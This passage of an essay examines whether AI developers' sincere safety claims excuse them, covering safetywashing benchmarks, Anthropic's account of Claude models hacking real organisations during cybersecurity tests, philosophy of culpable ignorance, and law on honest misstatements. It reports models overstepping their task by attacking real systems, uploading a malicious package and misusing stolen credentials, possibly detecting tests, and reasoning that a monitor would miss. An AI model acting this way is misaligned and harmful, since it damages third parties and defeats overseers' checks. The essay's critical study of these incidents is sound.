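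Knowing more doesn't make people good at measuring their own productivity. Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures could both be right, because people can do their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company as much. But in a 2025 trial with much weaker tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

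Insiders are therefore most trustworthy about facts they can look up, such as which models exist or what a test found. Their loyalty is more of a problem when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

### What a claim of safety needs besides belief

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, ask whether someone who calls an AI system safe knows this or only believes it. They think the person can know it if the claim is supported by a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting.

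One example is a system that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can do serious harm. Before anyone can claim the system is safe, somebody has to decide how many wrong predictions are acceptable, which is a value judgement. Whether the system stays within that limit is a question of fact that test results can help answer.

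Kaas and Habli illustrate the distinction with a lift. Engineers can measure whether its cables are a hundred times stronger than necessary, and people can separately argue that they should be a thousand times stronger. Amodei's 2025 statement that no unexpected behaviours had "risen to major levels of concern" combines both kinds of claim. He didn't say what level counted as major, so a critic couldn't tell whether to dispute that threshold or the measurements.

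Kaas and Habli also require that the belief come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The two percentages in the calculation describe this reliability. Even a good process can go wrong, so they call the result fallible knowledge. They think certainty about an AI system's safety is unattainable in practice.

A safety case can still be elaborate motivated reasoning if the developer writes it alone. Anthropic tried to guard against this in a report on whether its models might carry out sabotage. METR and an internal team assigned to challenge the argument wrote reviews after seeing evidence that wasn't in the report. They endorsed the company's risk estimate but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

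METR (2026) reacted similarly to the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic overall but doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that they might have missed more. This is a serious objection because a developer whose tests rarely find problems will believe that its models are safe whether or not they are.

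METR wrote this in March. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test in January.

### When better looks like safer

A developer can also run its tests honestly, report the results correctly and still be wrong about what they measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured safety or just general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

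Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test results that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

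| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, which scores conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Researchers had used MT-Bench as a test of alignment, but its scores correlated more strongly with models' general capabilities than capability benchmarks did with one another (67.5% on average). TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, had a correlation of roughly 80% with capabilities. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so more capable models were more dangerous by that measure.

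Suppose a developer trains a larger model in the usual way, its MT-Bench score rises, and the safety team reports progress on alignment. The score is real, and the team may sincerely believe it has made the model safer. But the larger model would probably have scored higher even without the safety team's work.

The study does not show that any particular company did this. A high correlation also doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since more capable models make fewer careless mistakes. Companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce some of the correlation by itself. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They argued that safety research should make models safer than they would have become anyway, and recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

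The models in the study are now very old, but researchers have built tests that address the problem. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues tried to separate honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. TruthfulQA was unlikely to show this, because a model can do well on it by knowing the answers.

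Companies have also begun to compare models that differ mainly in their safety training. Anthropic ran one such experiment because several of its models had broken into other people's computers. In September 2026 it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training made the model less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way justified its actions. Such a comparison is much better evidence of progress on safety than a new model's higher score.

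### The letter to Congress

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* revealed that three Claude models had hacked three real organisations. In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic judged this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise.

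Members of Congress wrote to the company on 10 August to ask for more information. Anthropic replied on 24 August with the letter on Nathan Calvin's list in thezvi. The letter blamed the misconfiguration and not "misaligned goals". A week later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that its preliminary investigation had found two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September the company published a full assessment, in which it judged the models' behaviour misaligned and withdrew its July explanation.

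Anthropic made the mistake because its models had regularly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted this as true. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

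For the September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The students who read the lawsuit before learning which side they were on had a similar advantage.

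A separate incident makes misconfiguration seem an even weaker explanation. In July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model often continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the situation from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. All four models faced the same situation, so most of that difference must come from the models themselves.

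The sentence in the letter to Congress may still be literally true. The September assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so "misaligned goals" could be the wrong name for what went wrong. But a member of Congress who read that sentence would naturally conclude that little was wrong with the models, which Anthropic no longer believes.

The letter may have been sincere. It repeated what Anthropic had said in July, and its writers may not have known what the investigators were finding. Or they may have known and preferred the milder version. Either way, Congress had asked what went wrong and received an explanation that Anthropic abandoned within about two weeks.

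July's report contained other claims that did not last:

| What Anthropic said in July | What it said in September |
|---|---|
| The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, which fits a pattern of more advanced models behaving better | Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued its attack in most reruns |
| A review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents | The review had missed some runs, which contained a fourth incident; a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious |

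All of these corrections made Anthropic look worse. If haste alone had caused the original errors, some of them should have made the company look worse than it was. A handful of errors can't prove a bias, and Anthropic says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Still, we'd expect this pattern from sincere people who hoped the fault lay in the set-up.

Outside scrutiny helped correct them. Anthropic noticed the missing test runs while gathering records for METR to examine. On 2 September, Casar (2026), the member of Congress who led the request for information, asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. The company disclosed the fourth a week later. Casar also objected that, because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside could check its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attacks.

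That assurance has held up fairly well. Anthropic later tested the safeguards and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three original attacks. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the activity as not real, much the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July.

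The company has since corrected another safety claim. It discovered that it had been running contractors' conversations with its models without the usual biological weapons filters, and had overlooked the contractors' platforms in its February risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has therefore changed its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The company also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

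Outsiders can draw the same inference about Anthropic's other reassuring claims, and trust them a little less. They should be careful when comparing Anthropic with its competitors, though, because a developer that never looks for its mistakes will have none to publish.

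## Does sincerity lessen the blame if the claim proves wrong?

W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, had faults from the start and has often needed repairs. He worries that he ought to pay for an expensive overhaul. But he tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that suspecting the builders is ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

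Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. The shipowner had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating. Even if he ended up unable to think otherwise, he had knowingly worked himself into that state.

Clifford then supposed that the ship was sound after all and made many safe voyages. He thought the owner would be just as guilty, and the only difference would be that nobody found him out. *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, Satta's guide to the essay, offers a modern version. You land safely in Los Angeles, then learn that the inspector never checked the plane, because checking was a nuisance and she had convinced herself it wasn't necessary. Most passengers would be angry with her. If Clifford is right, a developer that releases a badly tested model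 is equally to blame whether the model hurts thousands of people or nobody.

His two verdicts are hard to reconcile, though. If the owner is equally guilty whether or not everyone survives, it is unclear how his guilt can include the deaths.

### Objections to Clifford

One objection is that the shipowner's real fault was sending the ship out without an inspection, whatever he believed. He could have been certain the ship was sound and still had it examined, since so many lives depended on it. Clifford agreed that being sure does not excuse anyone from investigating. But he thought the belief mattered too, because people who have made up their minds cannot investigate as fairly as people in real doubt. The students who knew which side of a lawsuit they were on before they read the evidence had the same trouble.

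People can't choose their beliefs at will, as Satta illustrates by inviting readers to try believing, right now, that they are on a sinking ship with Clifford. It can still be fair to blame them for a belief, because they have some control over how they form it. Clifford's shipowner could choose whom to ask, which thoughts to dwell on and whether to call in a shipwright. A developer has even more control of this kind, because it decides which tests to run, who runs them and who sees the results.

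Clifford's general rule is harder to defend. He held that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and said that anyone too busy to study a question should have no time to believe. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people also want to believe truths, while Clifford cared only about avoiding errors. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James thought people may let their hopes decide a question if it matters, they have to choose, and the evidence cannot settle it. A belief can even help make itself true, as when someone wins a friend by trusting that the other person already likes them.

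James's argument might apply to a researcher deciding whether to spend ten years on interpretability. Nobody can show in advance that it will work, and few people would persist for that long without some faith in it. (Clifford would have let them try without the faith, since he allowed people to act on a probability they did not yet believe.) The argument does not apply to the shipowner. He could have learned a great deal about the ship from an inspection, he had time to order one, and his optimism put other people's lives at risk.

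### A test that nobody tested

Most of the modern debate is about when people are to blame for harm they didn't know they were doing, a narrower problem than Clifford's. Philosophers call ignorance "culpable" if the person is to blame for it because they should have found out.

Suppose Ruth leads safety at an AI company. Her team uses an interpretability tool to look inside a new model for signs of deception, and finds none. A colleague suggests first planting deception in some other models to see whether the tool can detect it, which would take three weeks. Ruth doesn't run the test. She sincerely tells the public that the model is safe, and the company releases it. But the model is deceptive, and several patients die when it sabotages a hospital's software.

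Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) coined the term "benighting act" for an earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant, such as Ruth's decision to skip the trial. If that decision was blameworthy, is Ruth also to blame for the deaths? Smith distinguished three answers. Conservatives say culpable ignorance is no excuse, so Ruth is fully to blame for the deaths. Moderates say it is a partial excuse. Liberals say it is a full excuse, so Ruth is to blame only for skipping the trial.

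There is a good argument for the liberal answer, though it sounds lenient. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who slips out of a training session to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the lesson on resuscitating infants. Later she uses the adult method on a drowning baby, and the baby dies. Smith thought that people are to blame for an act only if bad desires produced it, and by then Anne had only the admirable desire to save the child.

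Smith concluded in 1983 that conservatives and moderates could defend their positions only by accepting moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on how things happen to turn out. She now thinks that neither moral luck nor any other argument fully supports them. If she is right, Ruth is no more to blame than a manager who skipped the same trial but whose model happened to be harmless. This would also remove the tension in Clifford, since the shipowner would be guilty for deceiving himself and not for the drownings.

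Goodrich prefers the moderate view and thinks Smith looked for blame in the wrong place. In his account, a person who does something wrong is blameworthy unless they have an excuse, and good motives matter because they can provide one. We then have to ask how good Anne's excuse is, rather than explain how her cigarette makes her to blame for a death months later. She was trying to help but had skipped the lesson, which is not a very good excuse. Ruth's excuse is similar.

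### Tracing the blame back

Smith took it for granted that the earlier failure was blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen asked what would make it so, and concluded that people are to blame much less often than we think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reconstructs their argument, which goes like this for Ruth:

1. Ruth didn't know that releasing the model was wrong, so she is to blame for releasing it only if she is to blame for not knowing.
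2. She could not simply decide what to believe, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something she did earlier that kept her ignorant, such as skipping the trial.
3. She is to blame for skipping the trial only if she knew at the time that, all things considered, she shouldn't skip it. If she didn't know that, we have to go back to the first step and ask whether she was to blame for *that* ignorance.

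Ruth is to blame only if the search leads back to something she did while believing that she ought not to do it. Philosophers call acting this way akrasia. Zimmerman also requires that she was consciously aware of that belief at the time. He calls his view "pretty radical", according to Philosophy News.

Rosen's view is most attractive when people have been careful. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of notes from 1999, he describes a walker who strays onto private land. The walker should watch for signs, but nobody expects him to check the boundaries at the municipal office first. Rosen also thinks that even if Harry Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima was monumentally wrong, Truman was not to blame if he had reviewed the moral arguments as scrupulously as such a decision required. Similarly, if Nick Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence about neurons for years,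 it would be silly to blame the ones who studied it carefully.

But the argument also excuses careless people, as long as they never noticed that they should have taken more care, and this gives people a reason not to notice. An executive who suspected that a release was wrong could avoid blame by keeping busy until the suspicion went away.

### Potter, and a dog in a hot car

In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) tried to show where Rosen's argument goes wrong. Rosen had also claimed that nobody can confidently identify akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment), even in themselves, because it looks so much like a last-minute change of mind. FitzPatrick replied that he often knows perfectly well that he shouldn't be eating a big bowl of ice cream while he is eating it. People who feel guilty during an act usually haven't persuaded themselves that it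 is right.

His main example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks his business practices are acceptable, so he never acts against his own judgement. But he has heard plenty of criticism and dismissed it all as foolish without thinking about it. In business, he would never rely on a single firm of analysts with a vested interest in what they told him. He therefore knows how to examine an opinion properly, but has not bothered to do it with his moral opinions.

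FitzPatrick concluded that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so because of weakness of will or a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. Ruth probably meets this test if she skipped the trial of the interpretability tool out of overconfidence. Her company would not trust a virus scanner that nobody had ever tried on a virus, and a colleague had told her how to try out the tool.

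Neil Levy objected that people like Potter do not see their vices as vices. From their own point of view they have no reason to change, so he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to. This may be a fair defence of someone with a bad upbringing and nobody to correct them. It is a much weaker defence of a company, because its managers know that people in general are overconfident, even if they can't see it in themselves, and can appoint outside reviewers for that reason.

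George Sher went further than FitzPatrick in his book *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes hours to sort out, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She was not lazy or arrogant, and leaving the dog for a few minutes had seemed harmless, but most people would still blame her. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sher holds people responsible for wrongs they didn't notice if they had evidence that the act was wrong, their failure to recognise this fell below some standard that applied to them, and the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are.

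These views give different verdicts on Ruth, depending on why she skipped the trial.

| Why Ruth skipped the trial | Zimmerman and Rosen | FitzPatrick | Sher |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew she ought to run it, but wanted to meet the release date | To blame, though Rosen doubts that anyone could be sure she knew | To blame | To blame |
| She was overconfident and thought it unnecessary | Not to blame, unless her overconfidence goes back to a knowing wrong | To blame | To blame |
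| She meant to run it, but forgot in a hectic week | Not to blame, unless she knowingly did wrong earlier | To blame only if a vice such as laziness explains it | To blame if forgetting fell below the standard for her job and came from her own traits |

FitzPatrick's view seems the best guide for judging AI developers. Zimmerman and Rosen excuse too many people who could easily have learned the truth, while Sher's intuitions about forgetful people may be about something other than blame. The reviewer makes this last point with a ferry pilot who hits rocks while daydreaming. Whether he should lose his credentials is a separate question from whether his friends should think less of him. Similarly, Ruth might deserve to lose her job for forgetting without deserving the anger we would feel if she had refused to listen to her colleague.

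FitzPatrick also recognised that some questions are so hard that careful people can reach the wrong answer without being at fault. Whether interpretability is crucial to AI safety is probably one of them, but it isn't hard to find out whether anyone has tested a particular tool. A developer could therefore be blameless for overestimating interpretability in general and still be to blame for trusting an untested check.

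### Believing the warning

Ruth did not know that her model was dangerous. Developers who sincerely say that AI could kill everyone cannot use that excuse.

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. *Recklessness and Responsibility* (Albuquerque, 2024) describes a pharmacist, Jack, who gives a customer the wrong medicine because somebody else put it in the wrong capsules. He seems blameless. If Jack should have checked the capsules and it didn't occur to him, he was negligent. If he noticed that they looked odd and handed them over anyway, he was reckless, which most people would think is worse.

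Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers believe AI could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Fortune notes that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company. If he is right about the senior staff, the people who decide whether to continue development also know the most about the danger.

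Oddly, the sincerity that makes one developer more honest than another can also make it more to blame for the risk. Suppose three developers build equally dangerous systems and none of them can justify the risk. The first sincerely warns that its systems could kill everyone, and it is reckless because it builds them anyway. The second has never taken the danger seriously, so it is at most negligent. The third issues the same warnings as the first to attract investors, but doesn't believe them. It is lying and may be negligent about the danger, but it is not reckless in the way the first developer is.

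Anthropic's leaders could reply that they think the risk is justified. This would be a good defence if Zimmerman and Rosen were right, because the leaders would know about the danger without believing that they were doing wrong. Albuquerque argues instead that people can be blamed for an outcome only if they were aware of the risk and it was unjustified, but they need not have thought it unjustified. This seems right, since plenty of drunk drivers think they are fit to drive and are still to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero similarly argues that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is not their fault.

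Blaming developers for what they know might encourage them to keep quiet. But a developer's belief in the danger makes it reckless, and its warning only reveals that belief. A company that had the same fears and said nothing would be just as reckless, and would also be hiding the danger. A company could instead avoid finding out how dangerous its models are so that it could plead ignorance later. Thomas Aquinas called this "affected ignorance", and FitzPatrick thinks that even Rosen would blame people for it, because they usually know that they are keeping themselves ignorant.

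### "Others would build it anyway"

A sincere developer is reckless only if the risk it takes is unjustified, so whether it is reckless depends largely on its reasons for taking that risk. The most common reason is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. If so, one company's decision to continue may add very little to the danger.

Even a small increase in the risk of extinction matters because so many lives are at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, raising that risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is equivalent, on average, to killing 800,000 of them. People also don't usually excuse a serious wrong because someone else would have done it. For example, a hired killer is still guilty if his client could have hired another.

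Every company can use the same excuse about the others. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of a book that argues against building superhuman AI, describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons that Google would destroy the world even if OpenAI shut down. A Google researcher could say the same about OpenAI. Each might be right, and together they would still bring about what each of them fears. (The site thinks that incentives of this kind are only part of the explanation for the race.)

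Anthropic has a better version of the defence, that its presence makes the whole industry safer through a "race to the top". If taking part lowers the total risk, it is not reckless. But this is the kind of belief that worried Clifford, because it suits the people who hold it, other people's lives depend on it, and it is difficult to check. Anthropic has a right to the belief only if it has looked hard for evidence against it. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page on the same site, calls even the more cautious companies reckless, on the grounds that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like present methods. If that is right, being more careful than one's competitors is not much of a defence.

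### "The benefits are larger"

AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a developer could argue that these benefits outweigh the danger. If the danger is a 10% chance of killing everyone, the benefits would have to make up for an average of roughly 800 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so that is more than 13 years' worth of deaths.

On the most generous assumption, advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived, so each year of delay would mean 60 million deaths. Waiting up to 13 years would still be worth it if the wait removed the 10% risk. The benefits, which may be a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, are therefore a poor reason to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe.

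A developer could reply that waiting would not remove the risk, because its competitors would carry on. That may be true, but it repeats the previous defence.

Adding up lives also ignores who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 10% chance of killing a seriously ill patient who agrees to it, but may not do the same to a healthy stranger to learn something that would save twenty other people. AI developers are in a mixed position because nearly everyone might benefit from their work, but they and their investors would become extraordinarily rich while everyone else would bear most of the risk.

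### "The public was told"

Anthropic has been fairly open about the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that its founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The institute also lists several Anthropic posts on extreme risks, some with figures. By contrast, it found that the leaders of the Chinese company DeepSeek did not discuss such risks.

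Publishing a warning does not guarantee that people hear it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, and that some put it at 10%, 20% or far higher. The statement was more than three years old by then.

Even people who heard the warning did not thereby agree to the risk. If Clifford's shipowner had posted a notice that the ship had a one in ten chance of sinking, anyone who still boarded would have accepted the danger, at least if they had a reasonable alternative. But nobody can opt out of the risk from AI. Anthropic's employees have accepted it for themselves, and its customers have perhaps accepted a little of it by paying for the product, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot would die in the same catastrophe.

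Consent can't always be necessary, because people impose risks on strangers whenever they drive. But those risks are tiny, most people both impose them and benefit from the arrangement, and elected governments set the rules. A 10% chance of extinction is not tiny, and only a few companies can impose it. Governments could consent on the public's behalf, though imperfectly, by deciding which systems companies may build. Amodei has argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, which counts in his favour. But until it has that power and uses it, he is going ahead without the public's consent.

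None of the three defences is strong enough alone. The best case for Anthropic is that it makes the outcome safer and is trying to get governments to take over the decision. If it does not make the outcome safer, its leaders are taking a risk that they cannot justify and that they understand better than almost anyone. Caring about the people at risk would make them less callous than people who knew about the danger and didn't care. This would reduce their blame somewhat, as Truman's careful deliberation would have reduced his, but it would not make it acceptable to endanger those people.

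### Harm, deceit and repair

People who say that a company "at least meant well" may be confusing separate matters. One is blame for the harm, which depends on what the company knew, what it should have found out and whether it could justify the risk. Another is blame for deceit, against which sincerity is a complete defence. If Ruth believed her model was safe and was trying to give the public an accurate impression, she did not deceive anyone. The families of the dead patients could accuse her of carelessness, but not of lying.

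A developer whose safety claim proves wrong has a duty to repair the damage whether or not it was sincere, and perhaps even if it is not to blame. Rosen imagines an ordinary American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects thinks this is normal. Rosen argues that the father is not to blame, since seeing what was wrong would have taken exceptional insight. Yet if his daughters reproach him years later, Rosen thinks it would be unseemly for him not to apologise, ask for forgiveness and make amends if he can.

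Rosen also describes a careful driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver should not feel guilty, but he may feel terrible in a way that a bystander would not, because he caused the injury. Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". A developer whose well-tested model hurts someone is in a similar position. It should help the victim, find out what went wrong and warn other companies that use the same methods, whether or not the law requires it. It has more reason than the driver to compensate the victim, because it was selling the model for profit.

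A company can compensate the victims of a hospital failure, but if AI killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate and nobody to blame the developer. Holding developers responsible for this outcome, the worst they warn about, is useful only while they are taking the risk. Clifford's verdict on the owner whose ship arrived safely is therefore more relevant to them than his verdict on the owner whose ship sank.

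## How does the law treat a safety claim that was honestly believed?

A developer that can prove it honestly believed a false safety claim would win under some legal rules and lose under others. The outcome depends on who relied on the claim, where the developer published it, and whether it was a statement of fact, an opinion or a forecast.

### The tramway directors

In England, someone who sues for deceit will lose if the speaker honestly believed the claim, however foolish the belief was. The leading case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company in Plymouth published a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the company also needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors assumed this was a formality. Sir Henry Peek bought shares relying on the prospectus. The Board then allowed steam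 only on parts of the line, and the company failed.

The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they wrote. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is "careless whether it be true or false". The third kind of speaker is the one Frankfurt calls a bullshitter. Lawyers call this attitude recklessness, which here means indifference to the truth rather than knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

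Bad grounds for a claim still matter as evidence, because the worse they are, the harder it is to accept that the speaker believed it. Herschell also said he would find no honest belief if the speaker had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them". An executive who cancels a safety test for fear of the result could therefore lose a deceit case, while one who skips it out of overconfidence would win. Most motivated reasoning probably doesn't count as deceit, since people rarely notice they are doing it.

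Parliament thought the decision too lenient on directors, so the Directors Liability Act 1890 made them compensate investors for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they believed the statements on reasonable grounds. But the rule for deceit survives, and American courts generally apply a similar one to fraud. Only people who relied on the false statement can sue for deceit, so a patient who died because a hospital trusted a badly tested model would usually have no such claim.

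### Honest advertisers

American advertising law is much stricter. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and does not mention intent. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, whatever the seller believed.

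The Supreme Court had already taken this approach in *FTC v Algoma Lumber* (1934). Timber companies sold a yellow pine as "California white pine", a name the trade had used for decades. The Court upheld the FTC's order to stop using the name, and Justice Cardozo wrote that there was a kind of fraud in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation, however innocently made".

The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim *before* they make it. A developer that advertised, without testing, that its chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice would be breaking the law even if it believed the claim and the claim was true.

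Sincerity can still affect the penalty. The FTC can order an honest company to stop making a deceptive claim, but to get customers their money back in an ordinary deception case, it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves. Section 5's ban on deception covers only claims that matter to customers' choices. A claim that Claude's filters block malware might qualify, but Amodei's claim that interpretability is crucial probably would not.

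### "We believe" in a share offering

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a fact needed to stop its statements from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company was dishonest or even careless. If Anthropic had written that its filters covered every conversation with its models, and they did not, its sincerity would be no defence. (Directors and underwriters can escape if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for their belief, but the company can't.)

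Section 11 is harder to apply to opinions. In *Omnicare v Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it. The Supreme Court had to decide when an opinion like this breaks section 11.

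Justice Kagan began with the ban on untrue statements of fact. "We believe we are obeying the law" contains one factual claim, that the company holds this belief. The statement is untrue if the company secretly thinks it is breaking the law, but not merely because a sincere belief is wrong. A statement of opinion can also contain a second factual claim. Kagan's example was a manufacturer saying it believes its televisions have the best resolution on the market because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If it has no such technology, the statement is untrue even if the opinion is sincere.

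She added that a company that states a sincere opinion can still violate section 11 if it leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. A reasonable investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law will assume that the company has some suitable basis for saying so. The statement could mislead that investor if the company had never consulted a lawyer, had ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew that the government disagreed.

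Kagan set limits on this. Investors know that evidence often points both ways, so a company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Courts must also read the opinion alongside the document's warnings. And investors have to identify particular facts about what the company knew, or which inquiries it did or did not make, rather than simply argue that the opinion was badly founded.

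Justice Scalia agreed with the first half of this reasoning but not the second. He thought that people usually hear "I believe" as a report of the speaker's belief, not as a promise that the speaker investigated, and that the majority was inviting courts to second-guess honest opinions. He may be right about casual conversation, but a prospectus is different because investors know that the company knows far more than they do and that lawyers and executives spend months on the document. Williams's point that hearers rely on more than what a speaker literally says applies here too.

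### Forecasts

Congress gave honest forecasters extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A listed company that makes a forward-looking statement, such as a prediction of its revenue or a plan for a future product, can avoid liability in private lawsuits if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even if it does not, investors who sue lose unless they prove that the company *actually knew* the statement was false or misleading.

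The second way is even more lenient than *Derry v Peek*, because it protects a company that doesn't care whether its forecast is right, as long as the company doesn't know it is wrong. The first may also protect a cynical developer, because several federal courts have held that the company's beliefs don't matter if its warnings are good enough.

Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the 1995 Act's protection for forecasts, presumably because investors know least about a company at that point. If Anthropic had forecast in its IPO registration statement that interpretability would detect most model problems by 2027, the Act would not have protected it. It would have had to rely on *Omnicare* and the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from misleading anyone. A federal appeals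 court used this doctrine in 1993 to reject a lawsuit over Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus for the casino's bonds stated a belief that it would earn enough to pay its debts, but also gave detailed reasons why it might not.

### Anthropic's prospectus

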